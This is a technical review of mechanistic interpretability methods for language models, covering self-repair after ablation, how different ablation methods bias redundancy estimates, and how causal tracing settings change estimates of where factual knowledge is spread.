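A component's *direct effect* is what its own output contributes to the answer's logit, with every other component held at its normal value. Its *total effect* is the change in the logit when the experimenter ablates it and lets all later components respond. An early MLP block that adds "Paris" to the vector for "Tower" may have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because later attention heads use its output. The two effects should be close for a component in the last layer, since few components come after it.

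For a component in between, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also remove input that later components depend on.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Using 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, they examined every attention and MLP block at the last token of each prompt. They ablated a block by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt, and did this with 15 different prompts to reduce noise. They measured the effect on the logit of the intact model's top answer, relative to the average logit of all tokens.

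The direct effect was larger than the effect of ablation for most prompts and layers, and the two were poorly correlated except in late layers. Later blocks had changed their outputs, which counteracted the ablation. In one example, ablating the layer 18 attention block made the layer 20 attention block contribute more to the answer, while most other attention blocks hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

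Late MLP blocks also responded. Many of them normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, and they lowered it less when an attention block that promoted the answer was removed. Attention blocks accounted for more of the compensation after ablations in early layers, while almost all of the response to ablations in layer 23 of 32 came from MLP blocks lowering the logit less.

In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A block with a direct effect of 1 would then appear to have a total effect of about 0.3. In layer 23, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and ablated networks. That figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss it restored. On average, compensation was incomplete in every layer after the 13th.

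Dropout cannot explain self-repair in McGrath and colleagues' model, which was trained without it. Dropout disables random parts of a network during training, which makes backups useful. Earlier researchers had suggested it as the cause of self-repair in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues suggested that ordinary training might sometimes break components and so favour backups anyway, but they did not test this.

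### Where the repair comes from

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on ordinary text and in single attention heads. They studied models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families and defined repair as

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was usually incomplete.

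Part of this compensation needed no other component to take over. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size, a step called normalisation. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, and a head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5, and if normalisation then enlarges everything by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79. It has fallen by 0.21, almost the same as in Rushing and Nanda's example, although no remaining head or neuron has changed its output.

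They estimated that in many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average. Individual ratios could be extreme, so they limited each one to between 0 and 100%, and they treat the result as a rough indication. Freezing the normalisation factor at its value from the intact run prevents this compensation.

Another part of the compensation came from neurons that had been suppressing the answer. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in its layer made up for at least 10% of the direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that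 compensated most in more than 16% of the cases tested.

The amount of repair was also noisy. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's direct effect on another, where removing the head improved the prediction. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relation between those effects and the results of ablation. An average repair rate therefore cannot correct the result for a particular fact, and the experimenter has to measure the repair on that fact's own prompts.

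### Newer and larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide repair into reduced suppression, changes in other heads and MLP blocks, and normalisation. When they ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, repair totalled 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from reduced suppression, 0.51 from changes in other heads and MLP blocks, and 0.14 from normalisation.

They then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. When heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits were removed, the 410-million-parameter model recovered the whole loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38 logits. The smaller model had more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2. But the larger model still had working backups. In a separate test with a larger ablation, preventing selected backup heads from responding increased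 its loss from 0.58 to 0.88 logits.

This result comes from the name-completion task, in which the answer appears in the prompt, so it may not extend to stored facts. If it does, ablation misses less in large models than experiments on small ones suggest. Gong and colleagues also found that their method helped complete circuits in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. But its scores correlated only weakly with the repair that each head performed (an average rank correlation of 0.12 across 12 tests in GPT-2 small).

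Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B judge whether factual statements are true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal values towards their values on the opposite statement, and measured how much later components contributed to the verdict at each step.

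As the experimenters removed a signal, 68 of the 81 later components tested changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of those worked against that signal. A backup that switched on only after a failure would have stayed level and then risen. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest, though the tasks and interventions differed.

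### A second copy or a response to the intervention

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of a counterweight that was present before the ablation. Their evidence is strong for the components they tested, but they chose components whose weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsity. Judging a statement is also a different task from supplying its missing object. A straight-line response rules out a backup that switches on suddenly, but not one that responds gradually.

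Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found related behaviour in intact models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed too. Removing a layer would therefore also reduce the next layer's correction, which could look like repair even if the model had no other source for the fact. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern, so GPT-2 is a poor guide to how much of it to expect in newer models.

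Some later components increase their support for the answer when earlier ones are removed, rather than just ceasing to oppose it. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the eight backup heads together contributed 0.57 to the right name's advantage in the intact model and 1.68 after the three main heads were removed. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs then lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. These heads were carrying part of the answer, whether or not their response to the removal was a standing one.

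Even this kind of backup does not require a second stored copy. Suppose an early MLP block writes "Paris" into the vector for "Tower", and two later attention heads can each extract it. If one head is removed, the other can still extract "Paris", but if the early block is disabled, neither can, because both use the same stored fact. McGrath and colleagues ablated blocks only at the last token of the prompt, which left intact the information already written at the subject's tokens. The compensation they measured is therefore compatible with a single stored copy.

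To distinguish the two, the experimenter must remove components earlier in the network. This means disabling the components that supply the fact at the subject's tokens, freezing the normalisation factor, and checking whether the model still ranks "Paris" first under several wordings. If it does, removing the proposed second source as well should end recall, but removing only that source should not. The experimenter can also use a disturbance of matching size as a control. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) did this in an image model and found that compensation depended on what a block had computed, not just on how strongly the network was disturbed.

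## Why zero, mean and resample ablation disagree

A fact may or may not appear to have a backup, depending on the value that replaces a component's output. The same component can look indispensable under zero ablation and replaceable under mean ablation, because the two methods remove different parts of the output and some of the damage comes from the replacement value itself.

### What each method puts in

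Let A(x) be the output of component A on prompt x. Let M(x) be the intact model's next-token probabilities, and M(x; a) the probabilities after we replace A's output with the value a. X and X′ are independent random prompts from a chosen reference set, and E is the average over these prompts.

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[A(X′)] |
| Resample | A(X′) |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is an edited version of x |
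| Counterfactual mean | E[A(π(X′))] |
| Optimal | a*, the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X; a), M(X))] |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last of these. L is a loss that measures how far the altered predictions are from the intact ones. They use the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as the altered model gives less probability to what the intact model expected. The average loss after an ablation is its *ablation loss gap*:

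gap = E[L(M(X; replacement), M(X))]

No formula gives a* directly. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation choose the replacement without looking at the current prompt, so the replacement carries no information about it. Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement from an edited version of the current prompt. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the edited version might be "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the replacement would still carry the information that the answer is a city. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompt-based replacements partly because they let the experimenter change one piece of information and hold the others fixed. The result applies only to the piece that changed. For example, swapping "Angela Merkel" for "Joe Biden" in a prompt about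 who leads which country won't reveal components that only carry the information that the answer is a country.

### Two components and opposite verdicts

Suppose that components A and B each output 5 on prompts whose answer is "Paris" and 3 on all other prompts, and that the two kinds of prompt are equally common. The margin by which the network favours "Paris" is

margin = (A − 4) + (B − 4)

This is 2 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −2 on a prompt with another answer. Removing A on the Eiffel Tower prompt gives:

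| Ablation of A | Value put in | Margin | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | A is indispensable |
| Mean | 4 | 1 | B is a backup |
| Resample, "Paris" prompt drawn | 5 | 2 | A does nothing |
| Resample, other prompt drawn | 3 | 0 | the answer is a tie |
| Optimal | 4 | 1 | B is a backup |

A's output of 5 consists of an average of 4 and a deviation of 1, and only the deviation indicates "Paris". *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the output of attention heads the same way and points out that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Zeroing A lowers the margin by 5, but 4 of that comes from losing a constant that carries no information about the Eiffel Tower and that the rest of the network needs to work properly.

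B contributes 1 to the margin both before and after the ablation, which happens to be enough for the right answer. Calling B a backup also overstates the case, because its contribution does not increase to replace A's.

Ahmad and colleagues place all these replacements on a single scale, which they call the dose. For a replacement value v,

dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the component's outputs on two contrasting prompts, and Δ is its output on the other prompt minus its output on the current one. A dose of +1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. In the example, m = 4 and Δ = 3 − 5 = −2, so the dose is v − 4. Mean ablation has a dose of 0, and resampling has a dose of +1 or −1. Zero ablation has a dose of −4, so it does not so much remove the signal for "Paris" as put in four times the normal signal against it.

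In real models, the doses of zero and mean ablation vary from prompt to prompt, and the amount of self-repair varies with them. If a later component responds linearly, as most of those Ahmad and colleagues tested did, it will seem to compensate twice as much at a dose of −1 as at 0. They found that the response levelled off at doses beyond −1, so a large overdose is a poor guide to the effect of simple removal.

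### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt. *Spoofing* is the damage from information that the replacement adds. The replacement may make the model respond as it would to a different prompt, or it may conflict with what the other components carry and put later layers into a state that never occurred in training.

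A classifier that has two inputs and relies entirely on one component to distinguish them illustrates the difference between removing information and spoofing it. If that component's information is missing, the classifier should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead substitutes the component's output on the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. The substituted output is normal for that component, so avoiding abnormal activations is not enough to avoid spoofing.

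Among methods whose replacement does not depend on the prompt, optimal ablation always has the smallest gap. The proof is short:

1. Let g(a) be the average loss when the experimenter puts in the same constant a on every prompt. By definition, a* minimises g, so g(a*) ≤ g(a) for every a.
2. Take any other method that chooses its replacement R independently of the prompt. R may always be the same value, as in zero and mean ablation, or vary at random, as in resampling.
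3. Because R is independent of the prompt, the cases in which R equals a contain the same mix of prompts as all the others. The average loss in those cases is therefore g(a).
4. The method's overall gap is the average of g(R) over the values that R takes. None of these is below g(a*), so their average isn't either.

Step 3 fails for counterfactual ablation, whose replacement depends on the prompt, so its gap can be smaller than the optimal one.

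In the example, if the network converts its margin into a probability in the usual way, the average loss over both kinds of prompt is about 0.07 for optimal and mean ablation, 0.16 for resample ablation and 1.28 for zero ablation. The optimal constant equals the mean here because the margin is a simple sum and the two kinds of prompt mirror each other. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the rest of the network is linear in the component's output and the loss is the squared error. In a strongly nonlinear network, the mean can be arbitrarily bad.

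All the methods covered by the proof remove all the information the component carried about the prompt, so any loss above the optimal gap must come from spoofing. The optimal gap can also include some spoofing, because a component that always sends a strong, specific signal may have no neutral value.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over the reference set. On the Eiffel Tower prompt alone, a resampled value of 5 does no damage, while the optimal constant halves the margin. Optimal ablation may therefore not be the least damaging method for a single fact.

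### How large the difference is in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared the methods in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a name-completion task that does not test fact recall. They ablated each attention head and each of the 12 MLP blocks separately.

| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Average gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
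| Zero | 11.1% | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.0412 | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, at least 89% of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing. Zero ablation also ranked the components differently from the other methods. This affects an ablation curve because the ranking sets the order in which components are removed.

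The ablation method also changed how small a sufficient set of components seemed to be. Li and Janson searched for circuits by keeping some of the model's 32,491 connections and ablating the rest. With 1,000 connections left, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. A set of components that looks inadequate when everything else is resampled may therefore do well when the rest is held at suitable constants.

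Li and Janson also tested the circuit earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Under the other methods, an automated search found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less loss than the manual circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. They conclude that the older methods had penalised a good circuit for the effects of spoofing. The constants used in optimal ablation may also have made up for parts the circuit lacked.

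Resampling did badly partly because the name-completion prompts use several sentence templates, so a replacement often came from a different kind of word at the same position. On name completion, an optimised circuit had a loss of 1.779 under resampling and 0.264 under mean ablation. The losses were closer, at 0.056 and 0.033, on a second task in which the model completes a year and all prompts share one template. Resampling between different wordings of a fact will probably cause the same problem.

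In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) found a similar effect when they cut GPT-2 small down to the parts that a task needs. Their procedure works backwards from the last layer, ablates each component, and deletes it permanently if the predictions change by less than a threshold. At the same threshold, zero ablation generally left a larger circuit than mean ablation. They attribute this to zero ablation being more likely to push later components into abnormal states, which makes more components appear to matter.

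On the task of predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym, zero ablation could shrink the model by only about 20% before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation shrank it by 33% while keeping 100% accuracy, leaving only two attention heads alongside the MLP blocks. Someone using only zero ablation would have concluded that the task needs more of the network than it does.

### Newer models

Zero and mean ablation may disagree more in GPT-2 than in most models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both methods to disable the 1% of units most involved in various grammatical tasks. The accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models with high correlations, the units' average activations were close to zero, so both methods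 put in almost the same value. In GPT-2, the averages were often well away from zero, like the 4 in the example. Checking a component's average output is therefore an easy way to predict whether the two methods will disagree.

Later comparisons mostly fit this pattern. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks, including science questions. In their main setting, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for attention heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. Their conclusions were the same with either method. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a mathematics benchmark by 40.6 points with zero ablation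 and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between samples.

Agreement between zero and mean ablation does not show that either measures only the effect of deletion, especially when both insert nearly the same value. Counterfactual ablation can still give a very different result. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled the 0.1% of neurons most associated with language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 points under counterfactual ablation but only 6.2 under mean ablation, although both methods showed that the neurons mattered much more for language than for other tasks.

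### When wrong information does more harm than none

Unlike these comparisons, *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) used individual facts, with prompts from CounterFact. It replaced a component's output at the last token either with zero or with the component's output on another prompt of about equal difficulty for the model. In GPT-2 small, swapping the first MLP block's output produced an average squared change in the logit difference 2.31 times as large as zeroing it did. On "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", substituting the block's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from the model's top prediction to its 95th.

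Most of that effect came from changing the relation. The disruption fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the two prompts had the same relation but different subjects, and only to 0.172 when they had the same subject but different relations. The swap had made the model answer a different question about Yahoo, which is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense.

The milder effect of zeroing such a component suggests that the model can often recall the fact without it, which is what a test of redundancy measures. Guo and colleagues argue that zero ablation understates the component's role, and they are right that it carries information that the rest of the model uses. But wrong information from a component can disrupt recall even if the model could recall the fact without that component.

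Which ablation did more harm depended on the task. On name completion, zeroing the same MLP block did more harm than swapping it, but swapping late attention blocks did more harm than zeroing them. The ranking test also affected how many blocks seemed sufficient. When Guo and colleagues kept only two of the 24 attention and MLP blocks and zeroed the others, the two ranked highest by the swap test preserved 70.0% accuracy on factual prompts, compared with 57.4% for the two ranked highest by zero ablation.

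### Which way each method biases a redundancy estimate

If an ablation does too much damage, the remaining components look less able to recall the fact than they are, so the experimenter underestimates redundancy, whereas too little damage leads to an overestimate.

| Ablation | Usual bias | When the bias reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Too little redundancy, because it also removes the component's average output | The average output works against the answer |
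| Mean | Too little, if the average is an unnatural value for later layers | Most reference prompts have the same answer as the fact |
| Resample | Too little, because it brings in another prompt's information | The other prompt has the same answer |
| Counterfactual | Too much, because it keeps whatever the two prompts share | The edited prompt brings in a strong rival answer |
| Optimal | Too much, if the constant helps to supply the answer | The component has no neutral value |

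A small change to the example reverses the bias of zero ablation. If we replace A with a component C that outputs 3 on "Paris" prompts and 5 on others, and let the margin be (4 − C) + (B − 4), C carries the same information as A did, and the intact margin on "Paris" prompts is still 2. But zeroing C raises that margin to 5, so the model appears not to need C for this fact. On prompts with other answers, zeroing C raises the margin from −2 to 3, so the network now answers "Paris" to everything. A test on the Eiffel Tower alone would miss this, so we also need to test a control fact, such as the Colosseum's location.

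### Whether an optimised constant can supply the answer

Critics can object that finding the optimal constant by gradient descent works like a small amount of extra training. It might make unrelated components perform the task, creating a backup that the original model never had.

Li and Janson compared their circuits with random ones of similar size, training constants for both. On name completion, the selected circuit had a loss of 0.18, while the random circuits averaged 2.72. Under mean ablation, the random circuits had a loss of 4.53. The trained constants therefore brought the random circuits closer to the intact model but left them far from working.

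This is good evidence for name completion, where the right name changes from prompt to prompt and no constant can supply it, but much weaker evidence for a single fact, whose answer is always the same. If the experimenter fits the constant for component A only on different wordings of the Eiffel Tower prompt, the best constant is 5, which restores the signal for "Paris". The gap is then 0, and A appears to do nothing. Mean ablation fails in the same way, since the average over those prompts is also 5.

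The reference set should therefore contain many subjects with many different answers, so that no answer dominates, and exclude the prompts used to test the fact. The constant should keep the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's, as Li and Janson's does, because a constant chosen only to make "Paris" more likely could produce that answer on every prompt.

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may also activate a route that the intact model has but doesn't normally rely on. They think such dormant routes are unlikely for complex tasks because they would waste capacity. That is less reassuring for facts, since Hochman and colleagues found alternative routes for most of the facts they tested. A dormant route would mislead someone explaining how the model normally recalls a fact, but someone who wants to know whether the fact could survive a deletion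 needs to find it.

### Choosing a method and reporting the results

Optimal ablation is the best main measure of whether the model can recall a fact without a component's information. Mean ablation is a reasonable substitute when training the constants for optimal ablation would take too much compute. A counterfactual test with a different subject is a useful addition if both prompts have the same number of tokens, because it shows whether the component carries information about the subject in particular. Zero ablation is appropriate for claims about physically deleting the component, since setting its output to zero has the same effect.

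The standard of evidence should depend on the claim:

- *The fact needs this component.* Recall should fail under optimal ablation as well as under the harsher methods. A failure under zero ablation alone may be due to spoofing.
- *Other components can supply the fact.* Recall should survive optimal ablation with constants fitted on other facts, and random components with their own fitted constants should not do equally well in place of the proposed backup. Survival under zero ablation and resampling makes the claim stronger.
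- *The methods disagree.* The experimenter should give the range and leave the number of backups open.

The same caution applies to tests that alter whole layers, because a test that is adequate in one model can be misleading in another. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared two ways of deciding which layers of a model are redundant: copying one layer's weights over another's, and swapping two layers. In Qwen3-8B, removing the layers chosen by copying did several times as much damage as removing those chosen by swapping. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests led to equally good choices.

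For each method, a results table should give the logit difference, whether the answer was still right, the scores on the control facts, and the reference set used. For resampling, it should also give the spread over many draws, because an average can hide that some draws leave the answer untouched while others disrupt it. For component A, the table would list a margin of 2 for the intact model, 1 under optimal or mean ablation, 0 or 2 under resampling, depending on the draw, and −3 under zero ablation.

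## Restoring activations to trace where a fact is recalled

Ablation damages a run in which the model would have given the right answer, whereas causal tracing starts from a run in which the model no longer gives that answer and identifies activations that restore it. Tracing produces a profile of effects across the layers. Estimates of a fact's spread based on that profile can vary severalfold with the settings of the experiment.

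### Three runs of the same prompt

Meng and colleagues, who introduced causal tracing in 2022, run each prompt three times:

1. *Clean run.* The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves all its activations.
2. *Corrupted run.* The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which are the vectors that represent those tokens before the first layer. The model can still read the relation but not the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
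3. *Restored run.* The experimenter repeats the corrupted run, overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run, and lets the later layers compute as usual.

Let P be the probability of the right answer in each run. Then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of the restored activation = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives the share restored.

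In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that the model already knew, using ten noise samples for each. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones. Restoring the whole residual-stream vector at the subject's last token had the largest average effect at layer 15, raising the probability by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. A second peak appeared in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where attention mattered more. This peak was expected because the network's prediction comes from there.

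Meng and colleagues found further evidence for the role of the MLP blocks by restoring a vector while keeping the MLP outputs at that token frozen to their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs did not produce this pattern. The early vectors apparently identify the subject, and the middle MLP blocks have to process them before the answer becomes available.

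Individual facts vary a lot around these averages. When the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it was "Mitsubishi". Restoring the best run of ten MLP layers for each fact raised the right answer's probability to 23.6% on average, but restoring the best single location for all facts raised it only to 15.0%. An averaged profile is therefore lower than a typical fact's own profile, and probably wider. Selection explains part of the difference, because the highest of many noisy values tends to be too high.

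### Turning a profile into a spread figure

One way to summarise a profile is the effective number of components, 1 / (sum of p²), where p is now each layer's share of the summed indirect effects.

The profile has to use block outputs, not whole residual-stream vectors. Suppose the MLP block in layer 5 writes "Seattle" into the vector for the subject's last token, and an attention head in layer 21 copies it to the end of the prompt. The vector contains "Seattle" after every layer from 5 to 20, so restoring the vector at any of those 16 layers recovers the answer. The effective number would be at least 16, even though only one block wrote the information.

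Choe and colleagues use a different summary, the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If eᵢ is the effect of layer i and L is the number of layers, then

G = (sum of |eᵢ − eⱼ| over all ordered pairs of layers) / (2L × sum of eᵢ)

The Gini coefficient G is 0 when all layers have the same effect and close to 1 when a single layer of a deep network has the entire effect. In a four-layer network with effects of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, G is 0.25. If a 40-layer network has the same four effects and none in its other layers, G rises to 0.925, while the effective number of layers is 3.3 in both networks. G measures how unevenly the effect is distributed over the whole network, so it can differ between two models in which the same number of layers carry the fact.

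Neither summary distinguishes spread from redundancy. The effective number is 2 both when two layers each restore half of the lost score and when each restores all of it. The restored shares add up to 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so reporting this sum too would help tell them apart.

The height of the peak is a third possible sign of spread. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. All four main models had an early MLP peak at the subject's last token. But among facts that the models recalled with similar confidence, the peak in the diffusion model LLaDA-8B was only 18–57% as high as in Llama-3-8B. The paper concludes that the diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. That is plausible, but the peak may also be lower because a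 restored activation has more misleading information to overcome. In a diffusion model, every token can attend to the corrupted subject, including tokens that come before it.

### How windows of layers change the count

Restoring one MLP block's output had almost no effect in GPT-2 XL, so Meng and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of ten adjacent layers at a time and plotted each result at the middle of those layers. This makes the peak easier to see.

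Zhang and Nanda checked how much of the peak in GPT-2 XL came from using windows by comparing the effect of restoring several layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately. At the peak, the joint effect was 1.40 times the sum for three-layer windows, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. They suggest that the layers may perform part of the computation jointly, and that restoring a window also blocks corrupted information that would otherwise enter between its layers. They recommend trying single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects are small.

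Restoring a window of layers also widens the peak. Suppose that restoring layer 15 alone recovers a fact completely and no other layer helps. Single-layer patches then give an effective number of 1. With five-layer windows, those centred on layers 13 to 17 all contain layer 15, so all five recover the fact and the effective number is 5.

The problem gets worse when recall needs several layers at once:

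| Layers that must be restored together | Single layers | Three-layer windows | Five-layer windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 14–16 | no effect | 1 | 3 |
| 13–17 | no effect | no effect | 1 |

If recall needs k adjacent layers, then w − k + 1 of the w-layer windows contain all of them, unless those layers are near either end of the network. The effective number therefore falls as k rises, but a measure of spread should increase with k.

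A better measure is the size of the smallest window that restores a fixed share of the lost score, such as 80%. For the three facts in the table, this gives 1, 3 and 5 layers. The measure still overstates the spread when the layers that matter are far apart. If a fact depends only on layers 5 and 20, the smallest window covers 16 layers. Hochman and colleagues often found such gaps, so an experimenter who finds a large window should try removing layers from its middle.

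Restoring MLP and attention outputs separately can also hide cases where recall depends on both together. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restored different parts of the first nine layers of LLaDA-8B. Restoring the first layer's attention block and the next eight layers' MLP blocks together had an effect of 0.943, about the same as restoring all nine layers in full (0.936) and larger than restoring either part alone.

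### Noise, another subject or a constant

The method of corrupting the subject matters as much as the window. The usual method adds noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, which produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. The main alternative is to swap in a similar subject with the same number of tokens, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower.

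Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with another subject, using 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token, in windows of five layers, peaked clearly around layer 16. With replacement, the peak was hardly visible. Across window sizes, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise than with replacement.

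Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal operation as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small completing sentences about John and Mary. In clean runs, the heads that copy the right name gave it an average of 0.58 of their attention. With noise, they split their attention between the right name (0.26) and the wrong one (0.21). Zhang and Nanda then restored an earlier group of heads that direct the copying heads' attention. This recovered the full logit difference when the prompt had been corrupted by replacing a name, but only about half of it when the prompt had been corrupted with noise.

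When the Colosseum replaces the original subject, the corrupted run still contains the information that the subject is a landmark in a European capital, so tracing finds only what distinguishes Paris from Rome. This may partly explain the lower peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where possible, but they don't dismiss results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise.

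Li and Janson tried a third method, based on optimal ablation. They replaced the subject's embeddings with a constant, trained it on 60% of their prompts so that the restored run lost as little of the right answer's probability as possible, and tested it on the rest. For attention outputs at the last token of the prompt in GPT-2 XL, five-layer windows restored these shares of the lost probability:

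| Windows | Noise | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|
| Highest peak | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Average of those centred on layers 15–23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

By a rough calculation, the same model on the same prompts looks over four times as concentrated with the optimal constant as with noise. For the highest window and the nine middle ones, treating the middle ones as equal, the effective number of windows is 8.2 with noise and 1.8 with the optimal constant. The calculation leaves out all the other windows, so neither number estimates the model's real spread. The optimal constant also made it less necessary to restore layers in windows, because attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each restored more than 8% alone.

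Replacing the noise almost eliminated one peak and doubled the height of another. These results don't conflict, because one concerns MLP outputs at the subject and the other concerns attention outputs at the end of the prompt. But they rule out a simple correction, such as assuming that noise always exaggerates concentration.

The prompt's wording can also move the peak, as Benz and colleagues found with the Eiffel Tower. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect for general rules in Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. MLP effects peaked in earlier layers when the prompt expressed a rule as a formula or a description, and in middle layers when it gave an instance of the rule. Measurements of spread from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same corruption, window, score and type of prompt.

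### Relays, backups and storage

A large indirect effect shows that restoring an activation is enough to recover the answer while the rest of the prompt is intact and every later layer is working. A sufficient set must recall the fact with all other components disabled, so this result does not make the restored component a sufficient set. It also does not show how many backups the fact has.

Suppose the MLP block in layer 5 identifies the subject, and the one in layer 15 uses layer 5's output to add "Seattle". In a corrupted run, restoring layer 5 lets layer 15 add "Seattle", and restoring layer 15 supplies "Seattle" directly. Each restoration recovers the whole answer, so the shares add up to 2, as they would for two independent copies of the fact. But recall here needs both layers, so removing either one from a clean run stops it, whereas a model with two independent copies would still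 recall the fact after losing one. An experimenter who finds two peaks needs ablation to tell these cases apart.

Tracing and blocking can also lead to different conclusions about the same layers. Choe and colleagues found that in Qwen-2.5-1.5B the effects of attention blocks were highly concentrated in one early layer. They then repeated the tracing while holding the attention layers with the most concentrated effects at their corrupted outputs. The average indirect effect fell by only 8%, compared with 84% when they held the corresponding MLP layers at their corrupted outputs. In GPT-2 XL it fell by 31% for attention layers and 70% for MLP layers.

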